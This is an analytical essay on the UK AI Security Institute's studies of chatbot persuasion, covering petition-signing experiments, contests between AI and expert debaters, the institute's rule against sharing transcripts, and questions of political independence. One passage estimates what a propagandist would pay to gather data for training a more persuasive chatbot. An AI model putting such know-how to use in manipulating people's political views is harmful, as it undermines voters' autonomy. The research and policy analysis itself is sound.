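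All of this concerns studies that the institute did publish. In the December 2026 review, the AI Security Institute says that the team has run dozens of studies with over 80,000 participants. The persuasion, knowledge, advice and attachment papers account for about 54,000, counting the survey of voters and a small pilot. Some of the remainder took part in experiments that the institute published in 2026, and outsiders can't tell how many belong to studies with dull results that nobody wrote up. (The total is also lower than the "nearly 100,000" in the summary of Gausen's talk a year earlier. The likeliest explanation is that the institute stopped counting responses as people after *Science* corrected the persuasion paper.)

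Preregistration is a partial check on unpublished results, because readers can compare the public plan with what has appeared. The attachment trial's registered plan included weekly tasks in which participants discussed moral dilemmas with the chatbot and considered giving part of a £5 bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues collected those data and reserved them for a separate paper. If warmer chatbots had no effect on donations and that result went unpublished, anyone who had read the plan could notice it was missing and ask for it.

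## Contests with expert humans and the rule against sharing transcripts, 2026

Two more joint studies led by Kobi Hackenburg appeared in April and June 2026. The *Science* paper had measured what people thought after talking to a chatbot. The April paper tested whether chatbots could also get people to act, and the June paper tested whether skilled humans could do better than chatbots. Both abstracts give the number of responses or conversations separately from the number of people. The main text of the *Science* paper did not make this distinction until it was corrected in February.

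### Signing real petitions

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments with 14,779 British adults from Prolific, who gave 17,950 responses. The first took six days in September 2025 and the second took place in March 2026.

A computer assigned each participant one of eight real petitions, run by organisations such as the Woodland Trust, Liberty and the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. About four in five participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to sign without revealing this aim. The rest talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject, such as recycling. Conversations lasted seven minutes on average. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate page, enter their name and email address, agree to receive updates and press the button. Their details went to the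 petition website, and the researchers did not store them.

| Effect of the persuasive conversation | September 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Signed the petition | +12.8pp | +19.7pp |
| Gave charity money to the petition's sponsor, not an alternative | +11.3pp | +6.1pp |
| Share of own bonus donated | +4.9pp | not measured |
| Clicks in a dull task that raised money (out of 100) | +2.3 | not measured |

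The effect on signing is large, and giving a real name and email address requires more commitment than moving a slider. The effect on clicking is much less certain, because it is no longer statistically significant when the petition on child poverty is excluded. Participants may also have signed partly to please the researchers who were paying them, since a chatbot in the researchers' survey had just urged them to sign.

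Some of the petitions asked the government to change its own policy, for example by lifting the ban on work for people seeking asylum. Applying the estimated effects to the roughly 14,000 persuasive conversations gives about 2,400 extra signatures across the ten petitions. A state body had therefore helped to gather support for campaigns against state policy. The number is small and is not evidence that ministers were steering the research, but an opponent of any of these campaigns could reasonably object that a government experiment had helped it.

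A second ethics committee might have raised that objection in advance. Hackenburg and colleagues report approval only from the institute's own Research Assurance Board, although the first page lists three universities. The *Science* study had approval from Oxford and MIT as well.

The authors also had closer ties to government than before. Luke Hewitt, who listed only Stanford in the *Science* paper, now listed the institute as well. Of the five authors, only Ben Tappin of the LSE had no institute post. The paper has no funding statement, and its acknowledgements consist of the word "None".

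### Changing minds and getting people to act

The most important finding for other persuasion research is that effects on attitudes were only weakly correlated with effects on behaviour. In the first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues compared 15 combinations of model and instructions. The combinations that most increased support for a petition were not the ones that produced the most signatures, and the correlation between the two effects was 0.05. Across eight persuasion strategies in the second experiment, it was 0.18.

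One of the paper's headings describes the effects as "uncorrelated", which is a stronger claim than the data support. A standard approximation gives a 95 per cent interval of −0.47 to 0.55 for the first correlation and −0.60 to 0.79 for the second. Each interval is consistent with a moderately strong relationship. The abstract is more accurate in saying that the team observed "no evidence of a correlation".

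The comparison of strategies is better evidence that the two outcomes, attitude change and signing, differ. Telling a model to supply facts about the issue was among the best ways to change attitudes, as in the *Science* study, but it was the worst of the eight ways to get signatures. It raised signing by 16.2 percentage points, compared with 21.2 for helping people plan when and how they would act and 23.7 for letting the model combine all the strategies. All eight worked, and the differences between them were modest.

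The conversations changed attitudes mostly among participants who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who already supported it. Campaigners distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters, and chatbots seem able to do both. An institute that advised ministers using only attitude scores would miss the mobilising effect, which may matter more in a close election.

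### Debaters, canvassers and the public

The June paper, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The team collected 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people from Prolific, who could take part up to five times in the first three experiments. Another 295 people acted as the human persuaders.

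In those three experiments, each participant discussed one of ten positions on British policy, such as keeping the monarchy or raising the state pension age. Participants typed messages to either a person or a leading commercial model from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or xAI, without being told which. The models had instructions to use facts, the strategy that had worked best in the *Science* study. A typical persuasive conversation lasted seven turns and 14 minutes. A control group discussed a non-political topic with an AI.

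| Human persuaders | How the team found them | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | Prolific volunteers | 8.2 |
| Selected laypeople | Winners of a four-round online persuasion tournament | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | Competitors at world championship level | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 people from a British fundraising firm | 5.9 |

The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers and received the issues a week in advance. They moved opinion by 6.9 percentage points relative to the control group. The models moved it by 5.9 points more (interval 4.3 to 7.5), nearly twice as much in total. AI's lead over world-class debaters was a little more than half its lead over ordinary volunteers.

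The contest favoured AI in one respect, because it made canvassers and debaters type. Canvassers normally speak to people in person, and debaters to an audience. They might have been more persuasive if people could hear their tone of voice and see them, since a visible person is hard to walk away from. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this but point to earlier experiments in which video was only slightly more persuasive than text.

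### What the budget bought

The institute funded the June study. The published pay rates allow a rough estimate of its main costs, assuming a participant's session took 20 minutes and the canvassers reached the target of about 1,000 conversations in each of their two experiments.

| People paid | Hourly rate | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | £12 | 18,978 sessions of 20 minutes | £75,900 |
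| Canvassers discussing policy | £140 | 1,000 conversations of 14 minutes | £32,700 |
| Canvassers asking for donations | £140 | 1,000 conversations of 10 minutes | £23,300 |

Adding a third to the participants' pay for Prolific's fees brings the total to about £157,000. This leaves out the debaters, the tournament, the research team's salaries and the prizes, which included £1,000 cash bonuses. It also assumes the canvassers earned nothing while waiting for a partner. The team opened the study for four hours a day so that both sides would be online together, and paying all 19 canvassers for one four-hour session would have cost £10,640. A £200,000 grant of the kind the institute gives academics would probably not have covered the whole study.

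Large samples let the *Science* study detect effects of less than a percentage point. The June study did not need them for its main result. By the same formula, with a standard deviation of 15, detecting a lead of 4.6pp takes only about 170 people per group. The real number is somewhat higher, because each expert persuaded many people and experts differ in ability. Most of the extra money went on better opponents. If the AI had beaten only unmotivated people paid £12 an hour, the result would have shown little about AI, and critics could easily have dismissed it.

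### Slowing the AI down

After losing, the debaters received a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past performance and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The AI still beat them. The team then tested a handicapped version of the AI, and the coached debaters tied with it.

The handicap had two parts. The AI had to wait about 92 seconds before replying and keep its messages to about 51 words, which were the debaters' own averages in the first experiment. Waiting was easy to enforce, but the models often ignored the word limit. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore corrected the limit every day, using

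ℓ = (E − pM)/(1 − p)

where E is the debaters' average length, M is the model's average so far, p is the share of the conversations already collected and ℓ is the new limit. If the model had averaged 61 words at the halfway point, for example, its limit for the second half would be (51 − 0.5 × 61)/0.5, or 41 words. By the end, the averages should match.

The handicap cut the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants rated the slower AI's arguments as weaker and felt they had learned less, though they found it more human. Across all human and AI groups, the average number of claims accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in persuasiveness. After the team adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between humans and AI was too small to distinguish from zero.

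This is good evidence that speed and length explain much of the AI's lead. It is weaker evidence that facts explain it, because a longer message also has room for more examples, more courtesy and better answers to objections. The tie depended on coaching the humans as well as restricting the AI, so it doesn't mean the two are equally skilled when they type at the same speed.

Tom Stafford, a psychologist at the University of Sheffield, found the result reassuring, arguing in a commentary quoted in Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* that persuasion by facts is good news about human reasonableness. His argument depends on the facts being true, and Hackenburg and colleagues found that some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate.

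### Donations, fading effects and a new title

The fourth experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The team recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which the team told to explain what a donation achieves.

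In the version of the paper posted in June, canvassers raised donations by 6.4 pence per person relative to the control group (interval 0.0 to 12.8), and the AI raised them by 17.2 pence (11.3 to 23.1), about 2.7 times as much. The difference of 10.8 pence came mainly from larger gifts, although the AI also persuaded more people to give. The abstract of the revised version, dated 9 November, gives the ratio as "more than 3x", so the team seems to have changed the estimate.

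A £1 windfall is very different from the £36 that AppcoUK's donors had given on average. But this experiment shows that the AI's lead over professionals extends to at least one kind of behaviour, which the April paper had left in doubt.

The revised version also reports that the effect on opinions fell from 12.9pp immediately after the conversation to 1.9pp months later, about 15 per cent of its original size. If the humans' effects faded at the same rate, the AI's lead of 4.6pp over elite debaters would have shrunk to about 0.7pp. The lead may have shrunk further, because in the *Science* study conversation was more persuasive than a written message but also lost more of its effect. A campaign using such a chatbot would do best to deploy it shortly before polling day.

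Hackenburg and colleagues had called the June version *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*. The new title adds "in text-based dialogue", which describes what they tested more fairly, but the broader claim had already appeared in headlines such as Techdirt's. They also lengthened the reference list from 44 works to 74. The additions include research on campaigns that text voters and on chatbots in social media arguments, presumably to show that persuasion by text matters outside an experiment.

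### What the team said about its data

The revision made another change, to the statement about data. Over 12 months, the same lead author published four different statements.

| Version | Released | Reason given for withholding conversations |
|---|---|---|
| *Science* paper, December 2025 | Aggregated data and code | Privacy |
| Petition paper, April 2026 | "All code, data, and replication materials" | None |
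| Expert-human paper, June 2026 | Data and code sufficient to reproduce the results | None |
| Expert-human paper, November 2026 | The same, with measures computed from the transcripts and 24 example transcripts | Personal data, and possible use in training persuasive models |

The November statement is the most informative because it attributes the decision to an institute policy against sharing transcripts with third parties, not simply to the researchers' preference. The April statement is the hardest to interpret. Either "all data" included the conversations, in which case the policy did not exist yet or did not apply, or it excluded them and the word "all" was wrong. Readers of the *Science* paper could at least see that something was missing, and the team directed them to its project page for news about access.

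The policy gives a government body control over evidence on which the university co-authors' reputations depend. If a sceptical colleague asks them for the transcripts, they have to refuse, whatever they think of the request, unless the government changes its policy. The public files are in an online repository under Hackenburg's own name, with an archived copy elsewhere, so one researcher can correct a spreadsheet there.

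### Are the transcripts too personal to share?

People arguing about assisted suicide or immigration may mention an illness, a relative or an employer, and British data-protection law gives political opinions special protection. Removing names does not always keep people anonymous. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) warn in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* that the detail in such conversations can identify people indirectly, especially in small or divided communities.

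The June study's authors could also have cited the risk to its human experts. The study includes the words of 19 canvassers from one firm and a small group of elite debaters whom their colleagues might recognise. Sharing everything they typed along with a ranking of their performance could embarrass them professionally.

Yet the privacy argument does not justify withholding everything. The team that ran the 2024 conspiracy experiment released its transcripts after redacting personal information. Redacting 18,978 conversations would be a much larger job, though software could do a first pass and people could check a sample. The institute has already cleared 24 transcripts for release, about one in 790. Most of the private material is in the participants' messages. The AI's messages repeat some of it but are mainly arguments about policy.

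### Could the transcripts train a persuasive model?

The second reason has direct experimental support, because Hackenburg and colleagues used this kind of data to make the chatbots in the *Science* study more persuasive. Imitating 9,270 persuasive conversations had no detectable benefit, but learning from 56,283 conversations labelled with changes of opinion helped. The institute was therefore right to specify transcripts "annotated with persuasion outcomes", since the labels seem to make the data useful. The *Science* paper, however, cited only privacy as a reason to withhold its conversations.

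It is less clear how much protection the policy provides. That training helped downloadable models about as much as instructing a model to use facts, and it helped commercial ones less. The team has published its instructions in full, so anyone can copy them for free. A propagandist who also wanted the training data could pay for a new set of 56,283 15-minute conversations, which at £12 an hour would cost about £170,000 before fees. That would deter a hobbyist, but not a hostile state or a well-funded campaign.

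The two dangers also call for different precautions. Deleting the participants' messages would remove most of the personal data, and deleting the opinion scores would remove the labels needed for training. The institute could do both and release the AI's messages in random order, with nothing linking them to participants. Outsiders could then count the claims again and check whether they were true. They could not test whether false claims were more persuasive, since that requires the scores.

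The second reason implies that a government now holds tens of thousands of political conversations that could be used to train a persuasive chatbot. The policy restricts third parties, so it does not address concerns about the government itself.

### Who is responsible for the participants' data

Several parties could claim rights in a transcript. Participants would normally hold the copyright in their own messages, if the messages are original enough to qualify. The Crown normally holds the rights in work that civil servants do as part of their jobs, and Oxford might have a claim to work that Hackenburg did as a doctoral student.

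Under data-protection law, the relevant body is the controller. The AI Safety Institute's *AISI Research Unit Application Privacy Notice* (2024) names the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology as the controller because the institute was one of the department's directorates. The notice covers only job applicants, but the same reasoning would apply to experiment participants.

*RealityTest* (2026), another DSIT study, examined how people try to find out whether they are talking to an AI. Its consent form listed a DSIT employee, Sarenne Wallbridge, as principal researcher. Participants were told on the form that the department's researchers would process the data and that only a small number of researchers would see them in raw form. An internal DSIT committee reviewed the ethics and data protection, including whether the study needed a formal assessment of privacy risks.

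These documents and DSIT's contract with Prolific make the department the most likely controller of the joint studies' transcripts, at least until the institute moved to the Cabinet Office in July 2026. Oxford could be a joint controller if it helped decide why and how to use the data. That may depend on which organisation Hackenburg, a lead author who belonged to both, was working for at the time.

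The answer matters to participants because the controller must respond to their requests for copies of their data and deal with any leak. It also affects the scientific argument. The law allows controllers to share personal data for research if they have a lawful basis and suitable safeguards. A blanket rule against sharing is therefore a decision about risk, which the institute could revise, and probably not a legal requirement.

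### What outsiders can and cannot check

| Check on the June study | Possible with the public files? |
|---|---|
| Recalculate the AI's lead over each human group | Yes |
| Test whether dropouts or repeat participants change the result | Yes |
| Test whether the number of claims predicts persuasiveness | Yes, using the team's own counts |
| Recount the claims, or judge their accuracy | No |
| See whether a human persuader pasted in a chatbot's text | No |
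| Look for flattery, pressure or invented personal stories | Only in the 24 examples |

Anyone who doubts the main result, that AI beat the debaters, can therefore download the data and check thoroughly whether the lead holds.

The explanation for the result is harder to test. It depends on software that extracted the claims from every message, and the software had to work equally well on AI and human writing. An AI tends to write complete sentences with a statistic in each, while a hurried debater might make the same point in half a sentence and leave out the figure. If the software missed more of the debaters' claims than the AI's, the link between facts and persuasion would look stronger than it is. For the *Science* study, Hackenburg and colleagues compared the software's counts with professional fact-checkers' counts and found a correlation of 0.87, but GPT-4o wrote all of the messages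 they compared.

The transcripts are also worth reading because only they could show whether any of the human persuaders cheated. The persuaders worked online for cash prizes, and some had easy access to commercial chatbots. Anyone who secretly used one would have made the humans look better, so the AI would still have won, by more than the reported margin.

Wardle and colleagues, who were not part of the conspiracy study, analysed its redacted transcripts to find out why some people resisted the chatbot. Some participants thought it was gullible because it trusted official sources, and others were angry at having to argue with a machine. Wardle and colleagues also found that the chatbot often used techniques from motivational interviewing, a style of counselling, without being told to. The ratings taken before and after the conversation showed none of this. Transcripts from other studies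 might likewise show how debaters lost to AI, or whether Claude made participants feel guilty about keeping their £1.

### Access in a secure facility

Wardle and colleagues suggest tiered access as one way to balance openness against privacy. Anyone could download the numerical data, but only approved researchers working under supervision could see the sensitive text. The Office for National Statistics has for years given accredited researchers similar access to confidential records.

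A researcher seeking access to the institute's transcripts might submit a short plan, for example to recount the claims in 2,000 conversations. After approval and training, the researcher would sign an agreement and read the text on a machine that blocks copying and has no internet connection. Staff would inspect the results before they left the facility. A table of claim counts would pass easily, but quotations would need closer attention because they might identify someone.

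This would answer both of the institute's objections fairly well. Only a few vetted people would see the personal data, and nobody could take away thousands of labelled conversations to train a model. Determined visitors could still remember or write down a handful of conversations, but too few to train a model.

Researchers could not send the text to a commercial model for coding, so the facility would need its own model and processors. Checking facts also requires a web search. One solution would be to extract the claims inside the facility, remove anything personal and check the claims outside it. Staff would have to supervise this work, and perhaps few academics would apply. Still, a small service would probably cost little per year compared with the £5 million contract with Prolific.

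Consent is a greater obstacle for the existing data. If participants in the joint studies read a form like the one for *RealityTest*, they may have expected that only a few researchers, perhaps all inside government, would see what they wrote. Opening the transcripts to outsiders, even in a locked room, could go against that expectation. The institute could avoid the problem in future by adding a sentence to its consent forms, as in the conspiracy study, where participants were told that their data might go into online repositories.

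The institute would also have to give up some control over who can read the transcripts. If its own managers approved the applications, they could turn away the critics whose checks would be most convincing, and nobody outside would know. A university data archive or an independent panel could decide instead and publish its reasons for any refusal. Researchers would also need the right to publish their findings once staff had checked them for personal data, so that the institute could not block conclusions that differed from its own.

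## Political control after the move to the Prime Minister's office, July 2026

On 21 July 2026 Andy Burnham, the new Prime Minister, abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and moved the AI Security Institute to the centre of government. Angela Smith, the Leader of the House of Lords, announced the changes in a written statement, as Markson (2026) reported in *Antonia Romeo to lead new Office for the PM and Cabinet*. The changes took effect that day where possible. Ministers did not need an Act of Parliament to move the institute, because it is part of a department and has no separate legal existence.

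The fact sheet *Machinery of Government changes* places the institute in the Cabinet Office after the move, while the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* places it in the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Both can be right, because the new Office contains 10 Downing Street, a branch called No.10 North and the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve the Prime Minister and cabinet. On 30 November, new pages on the institute's website still had a footer that placed it in the abolished department.

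The institute now sits alongside an AI Taskforce, chaired by Lord Vallance, which directs the government's AI strategy. In September Burnham's government made Jade Leung both vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). Leung therefore helps to run the body that produces the evidence and advises the body that acts on it. This may get findings to ministers faster, but it also makes the two bodies harder to tell apart.

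### What ministers have said about independence

Smith said that moving AI strategy, public-sector AI adoption and the institute reflected the urgency of transforming public services. The fact sheet gives the same reason and contains no commitment about the independence of the institute's research.

Ministers have praised the research in other settings. In a parliamentary answer, *AI Security Institute*, Lloyd (2025) called the institute "committed to rigorous, scientific research". In another, *Artificial Intelligence*, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote in April 2026 that its role was to build evidence to inform government decisions. In an October speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), Narayan called it "a brilliant part of the British state". These statements don't settle whether the institute is free to publish findings that ministers dislike,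 since a research body can be rigorous and useful to them without that freedom.

Parliament could scrutinise the institute, but one committee had trouble arranging a meeting. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to the institute's director that the institute had not confirmed a July request until September, and had then offered a date when MPs were away. The institute was changing departments at the time, which may explain the delay.

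### The objection to government persuasion research

A government has positions on the policies that chatbots argue about in these experiments. Its ministers want to win elections, and the experiments measure what changes voters' minds. Officials who answer to those ministers pay for the work, help choose the subjects and hold the transcripts. In July these officials moved from a technology department to an office whose stated purpose is to keep the centre of government focused on the Prime Minister's priorities.

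Some of the findings would interest campaign managers. In the study of expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues found that 48 per cent of people who had opposed a policy supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group. AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 percentage points) than among the better informed (5.4 points).

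Publication removes most of the ministers' advantage, because opposition parties can read the same paper, but ministers can still learn the results first. The institute finished its first petition experiment in September 2025 and published it the following April. Ministers could therefore have known almost seven months before their opponents that a chatbot was good at mobilising people who already agreed with a cause. Nothing suggests that anyone asked for the results early or used them, but government rules allow officials to brief ministers on findings at any point in a study.

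The advantage would also fade. When the team contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations, most of AI's effect had gone and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. AI still had a 1.5pp advantage over the human persuaders (interval 0.5 to 2.4). A government would gain little from persuading people in the middle of a parliament and more in the last weeks of a campaign.

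Ministers can direct the institute. In a 2025 UK government letter, a minister reported having "instructed the Institute" to lead on testing open and closed models from any source, and having set up a team on criminal misuse. The letter was about security, but the Human Influence team is in the same organisation and answers to the same ministers. Since ministers can create teams there, they can presumably also close this one.

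Some evidence suggests that officials do not remove everything that embarrasses the state. In the same paper, five institute staff and three academics warned that persuasive AI could concentrate influence in already powerful actors, including nation states. In the April paper, chatbots gathered signatures against government policy. A ministry trying to protect itself would probably have cut both, though readers cannot know what it might have cut elsewhere.

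### How well the safeguards work

The joint studies have several protections against political interference. The table compares three papers on some of them.

| Paper | Authors | Authors with no institute post | Who chose the issues | Competing interests declared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Science* persuasion study, 2025 | 10 | 5 | The research team, starting from YouGov polls | None |
| Petitions, 2026 | 5 | 1 | The research team, from existing petitions | None |
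| Expert humans, 2026 | 8 | 3 | Elite debaters, by vote | None |

Preregistration worked reasonably well in the petition study. Hackenburg and colleagues disclosed that their analysis of the link between attitudes and behaviour was exploratory in the first experiment, and they preregistered it for the second. But a preregistered plan applies only to the study it describes. The team registered the first experiment with AsPredicted, which keeps a plan private until the authors release it. If a department stopped a study halfway, outsiders might never learn that a plan existed.

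Political balance among the issues offers only limited protection against accusations of partisanship. The ten petitions included demands for proportional representation, nuclear disarmament, less economic inequality and the right of asylum seekers to work. Others concerned trees, pigs and disabled children, which have supporters in every party. None called for lower immigration, lower taxes or longer prison sentences. This doesn't bias a comparison between persuasion strategies, but a future right-wing government could describe the study, with some justification, as a state experiment in promoting causes popular on the left.

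The study of expert humans used a better method. The elite debaters voted on which policy positions to argue, and every other group of persuaders then used the same ones. The debaters chose positions they expected to argue well, which doesn't guarantee balance, but a minister would have found it difficult to influence the choice.

University ethics committees check whether researchers treat participants properly, for example whether the consent form is clear or a debrief corrects false claims. They rarely ask whether the topic suits the funder, so a study can meet all their requirements and still serve a minister's interests. The only approval reported for the petition study came from the institute's own board.

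Outside co-authors can object to a misleading claim or take their names off the paper, but how much this protects readers depends on what work they did. In the *Science* study, two academics without institute posts helped analyse the data. In the petition study, the list of contributions credits the one outsider, Ben Tappin of the LSE, with design and writing only. Everyone credited with running the experiments or analysing the results had a post at the institute. Tappin may well have seen the data, but a sceptic would want to know that someone outside government had worked with it.

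Journals add independent reviewers and an editor whom ministers do not employ. But journals can improve only the papers they receive, and a department that wanted to hide a result would not submit it. Publication rules inside government are supposed to address this.

### Rules on publishing government research

Government Social Research, the civil service's profession for social researchers, has a protocol for releasing research that departments conduct or commission. The protocol's five principles, last revised in 2022, require departments to make research public, release it promptly, do so in a way that promotes trust, plan how to communicate it, and make clear who is responsible for releasing it.

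The protocol is compulsory for government departments but only encourages agencies and other public bodies to comply. The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of a department, so the protocol almost certainly binds it. Moving to the Cabinet Office doesn't change this, because the Cabinet Office is also a department. If ministers turned the institute into an arm's-length body to give it more independence, the protocol could stop being compulsory for it.

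The remaining doubt is whether persuasion experiments count as social research. The previous edition of the protocol, Government Social Research's *Publishing research and analysis in government* (2015), defines its subject as systematic data collection that uses scientific methods and is meant to produce robust information about an issue, a policy or a group of people. An experiment on how 14,779 adults respond to political chatbots fits that description. But each department's top official appoints someone to decide what the protocol covers, so an official in the institute's own department would judge its case.

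The 2015 edition also explains how the principles work in practice:

- Departments normally have 12 weeks to publish, starting when they agree the final version.
- Research intended for an academic journal is exempt from the limit, because the journal determines the timing.
- Departments may withhold research that threatens national security, would destabilise the economy or is otherwise not in the public interest to release. They may also leave out poor-quality work.
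- Nobody may alter, withhold or delay findings for political reasons, and there must be no "perception of opportunity" to do so.
- Officials may brief ministers during a study, and may time publication to coincide with a ministerial announcement.

The 12-week limit is easier to meet than it looks because it starts only when officials agree a final version. A department could keep a paper in draft for a year and still comply. The institute's survey of voters took about 14 months to appear, but this would break the rule only if officials had agreed the final version more than 12 weeks before publication. Sending a paper to *Science* exposes it to independent review, but the journal exemption also removes the deadline.

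The ban on political interference is much stricter, because it also covers the appearance of an opportunity to interfere. The move did not break this rule, but the institute will find it harder to show that it meets the standard when its research team works beside the Prime Minister's staff, even if everyone behaves well.

The 2022 revision added a useful requirement that departments publish research protocols and analysis plans in advance, which goes further than registering a plan privately. Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, was one of the three officials who signed off the new version. As chair of the AI Taskforce, he would be well placed to insist that the institute follow it.

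Enforcement is mostly internal. Under the 2015 edition, senior analysts monitor whether departments publish on time and refer persistent problems to a higher committee. Official statistics have stronger protection because a 2007 law makes the UK Statistics Authority responsible for their integrity. The Authority's regulatory arm, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2025), has also set standards for how officials use research in public. These apply to blogs, press releases and speeches, so they would cover the old sample size that stayed on the institute's website after *Science* corrected the paper.

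No rule covers everything the institute's leaders write. On 30 November 2026 Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that humans must always retain control over AI, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Ten minutes after posting that announcement, No 10 published a letter to him from the AI Security Institute (2026), signed by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell. The research protocol doesn't apply to the letter because it is correspondence. Governments are entitled to publish their experts' advice alongside a policy, but doing so makes it harder for those experts to be seen as detached when their next study supports that policy.

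### What happens during an election

Civil servants face extra restrictions in the weeks before an election, so that the government cannot use public resources to help the party in power. Section K of the Cabinet Office's *General election guidance 2024* (2024), on social research, instructs officials to postpone or abandon one-off surveys that may cause controversy or relate to an election issue. They should also hold back any research whose precise release date they had not already announced.

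The institute surveyed people about chatbots and voting around the general election of July 2024. If any of the fieldwork took place before polling day, someone must have decided that asking voters where they got their political information was neither controversial nor related to an election issue. That decision would be defensible for a neutral questionnaire but much harder to defend for a chatbot that argues for lower immigration. The next general election must take place by August 2029, and under similar guidance the institute would have to suspend its persuasion experiments before the vote, when they would be most informative.

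Rules for other elections are looser. The Cabinet Office's *May 2026 Elections* (2026) told UK civil servants to take special care from 26 March for Scotland, 8 April for Wales and 16 April for local elections in England. The institute's second petition experiment finished on 17 March, but the paper came out in April. The interval before the September follow-up also implies that some of the canvassers' conversations about British policy took place around April. Neither the publication nor the conversations appear to have breached the guidance, which refers social researchers to the publication protocol and has no instruction to postpone controversial surveys.

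Before the 2017 general election, some government-funded researchers refused to comment on their own work because they wrongly believed that the pre-election restrictions on officials also applied to them, according to Civil Service World's *Pre-election guidance issued as restrictions on officials come into force*. After scientific organisations complained, the Cabinet Office stated in 2018 that the rules were not meant to restrict independent commentary. In *pre election period*, a Science Media Centre message to scientists, Fox (2024) reported that the official in charge had called advice restricting academics "overreach".

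The 2026 guidance extends this exemption to academics who hold public appointments or non-executive roles in government. It doesn't mention academics whom a department employs as researchers. During a campaign, Tappin could therefore discuss a joint study on the radio, while Kobi Hackenburg, who has posts at Oxford and the institute, might have to decline. The Department for Education's *Pre-election periods* warns the department's researchers that breaking the rules could be a disciplinary offence. An academic with a joint affiliation would be wise to get written permission before the campaign starts.

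### Declaring an employer as an interest

Both 2026 papers declare no competing interests, although most of their authors had posts at the institute, which also funded the study of expert humans. The declarations are accurate if "competing interests" means only outside payments, shares or patents, as researchers often assume.

The affiliations on a paper's first page don't always supply the details missing from a declaration. Luke Hewitt is listed with both Stanford and the institute in April, but only with Stanford in the study of expert humans. Hewitt may have left the institute between the two, or may have done the later work entirely at Stanford. A line in the declaration giving the dates of each post would have settled this.

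Journals commonly ask authors to disclose more than outside payments. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors wants authors to name their funders, explain what part the funders played in designing the study, handling the data and writing the paper, and report any restriction on submitting it for publication. These rules are for medical journals, and a preprint need not follow them, but the same disclosures are relevant to a government study.

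A fuller declaration, with invented details, might read: "Four authors work for the institute, which funded the study. Ministers received the results in January. The institute could have delayed publication on security grounds but did not." Readers would then not have to guess how much power the funder had, though the competing interest would remain.

### Whether sponsorship changes findings or trust

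The best-known evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine, where reviewers have repeatedly found that trials paid for by drug companies favour the company's product more often than other trials do. That pattern is a reason for caution, but it transfers poorly to a persuasion study because the direction of any bias is unclear. A drug company wants its drug to work, whereas a government might want AI to look dangerous, to justify the institute's budget, or harmless, to encourage people to use it. Readers therefore can't simply discount the results by some amount.

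Academics' self-censorship in 2017 may be a better guide to how government influence works. They kept quiet because they misread a rule and assumed that the funder would object, not because a minister had ordered them to. An institute researcher might likewise never propose a study of the government's own chatbots, and neither preregistration nor peer review would reveal the omission.

Trust is easier to measure. Researchers could show people a summary of a persuasion study, randomly attributed to either the Prime Minister's office or a university, and ask how far they trust it on a scale from 0 to 100. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, detecting a 3-point difference would take about 1,090 people per group. At £12 an hour for a five-minute survey, paying participants would cost roughly £2,200 before fees. A university should run the survey, since people who distrust the government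 would have little reason to believe the institute's finding that people trust it.

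## Studies made by universities alone and with companies

A university team can study AI's influence on people without a government partner, either by working with the company that makes the product or by paying for access to a model and running the study itself. Social scientists tried working with Facebook years before the AI Security Institute existed, and the problems they had help identify the risks of the institute's arrangement.

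### Facebook's partnerships with academics

In April 2018, soon after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, Facebook agreed to share data through Social Science One, an organisation that Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford set up for the purpose. Charitable foundations paid for the research. A small commission of academics signed confidentiality agreements, learned what data Facebook held and chose the topics, but gave up the right to publish anything based on what they saw. Other academics applied for access to the data, and Facebook could not veto their papers.

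Facebook took almost two years to release the main dataset. In February 2020 it published statistics on about 38 million web links that its users had shared, with random noise added to protect privacy. Fabio Giglietto of the University of Urbino later noticed that the numbers didn't match a report Facebook had published, and in September 2021 the company admitted that it had left out about half of its American users, those with no detectable political leaning. Other researchers had already used the data in studies, and they could not have checked it against the original data because only Facebook had it.

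For the 2020 US election, Facebook (now Meta) let 17 outside researchers plan experiments with its staff, and both groups co-authored the papers. This makes the project the closest precedent for the institute's joint studies. Meta paid the project's costs but did not pay the academics, who had the final say over the text. Only Meta's employees could handle the raw data, and academics can't ask for data they don't know a company records. Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, the project's independent observer, judged the research trustworthy but called the result "independence by permission" in a 2023 commentary in *Science*.

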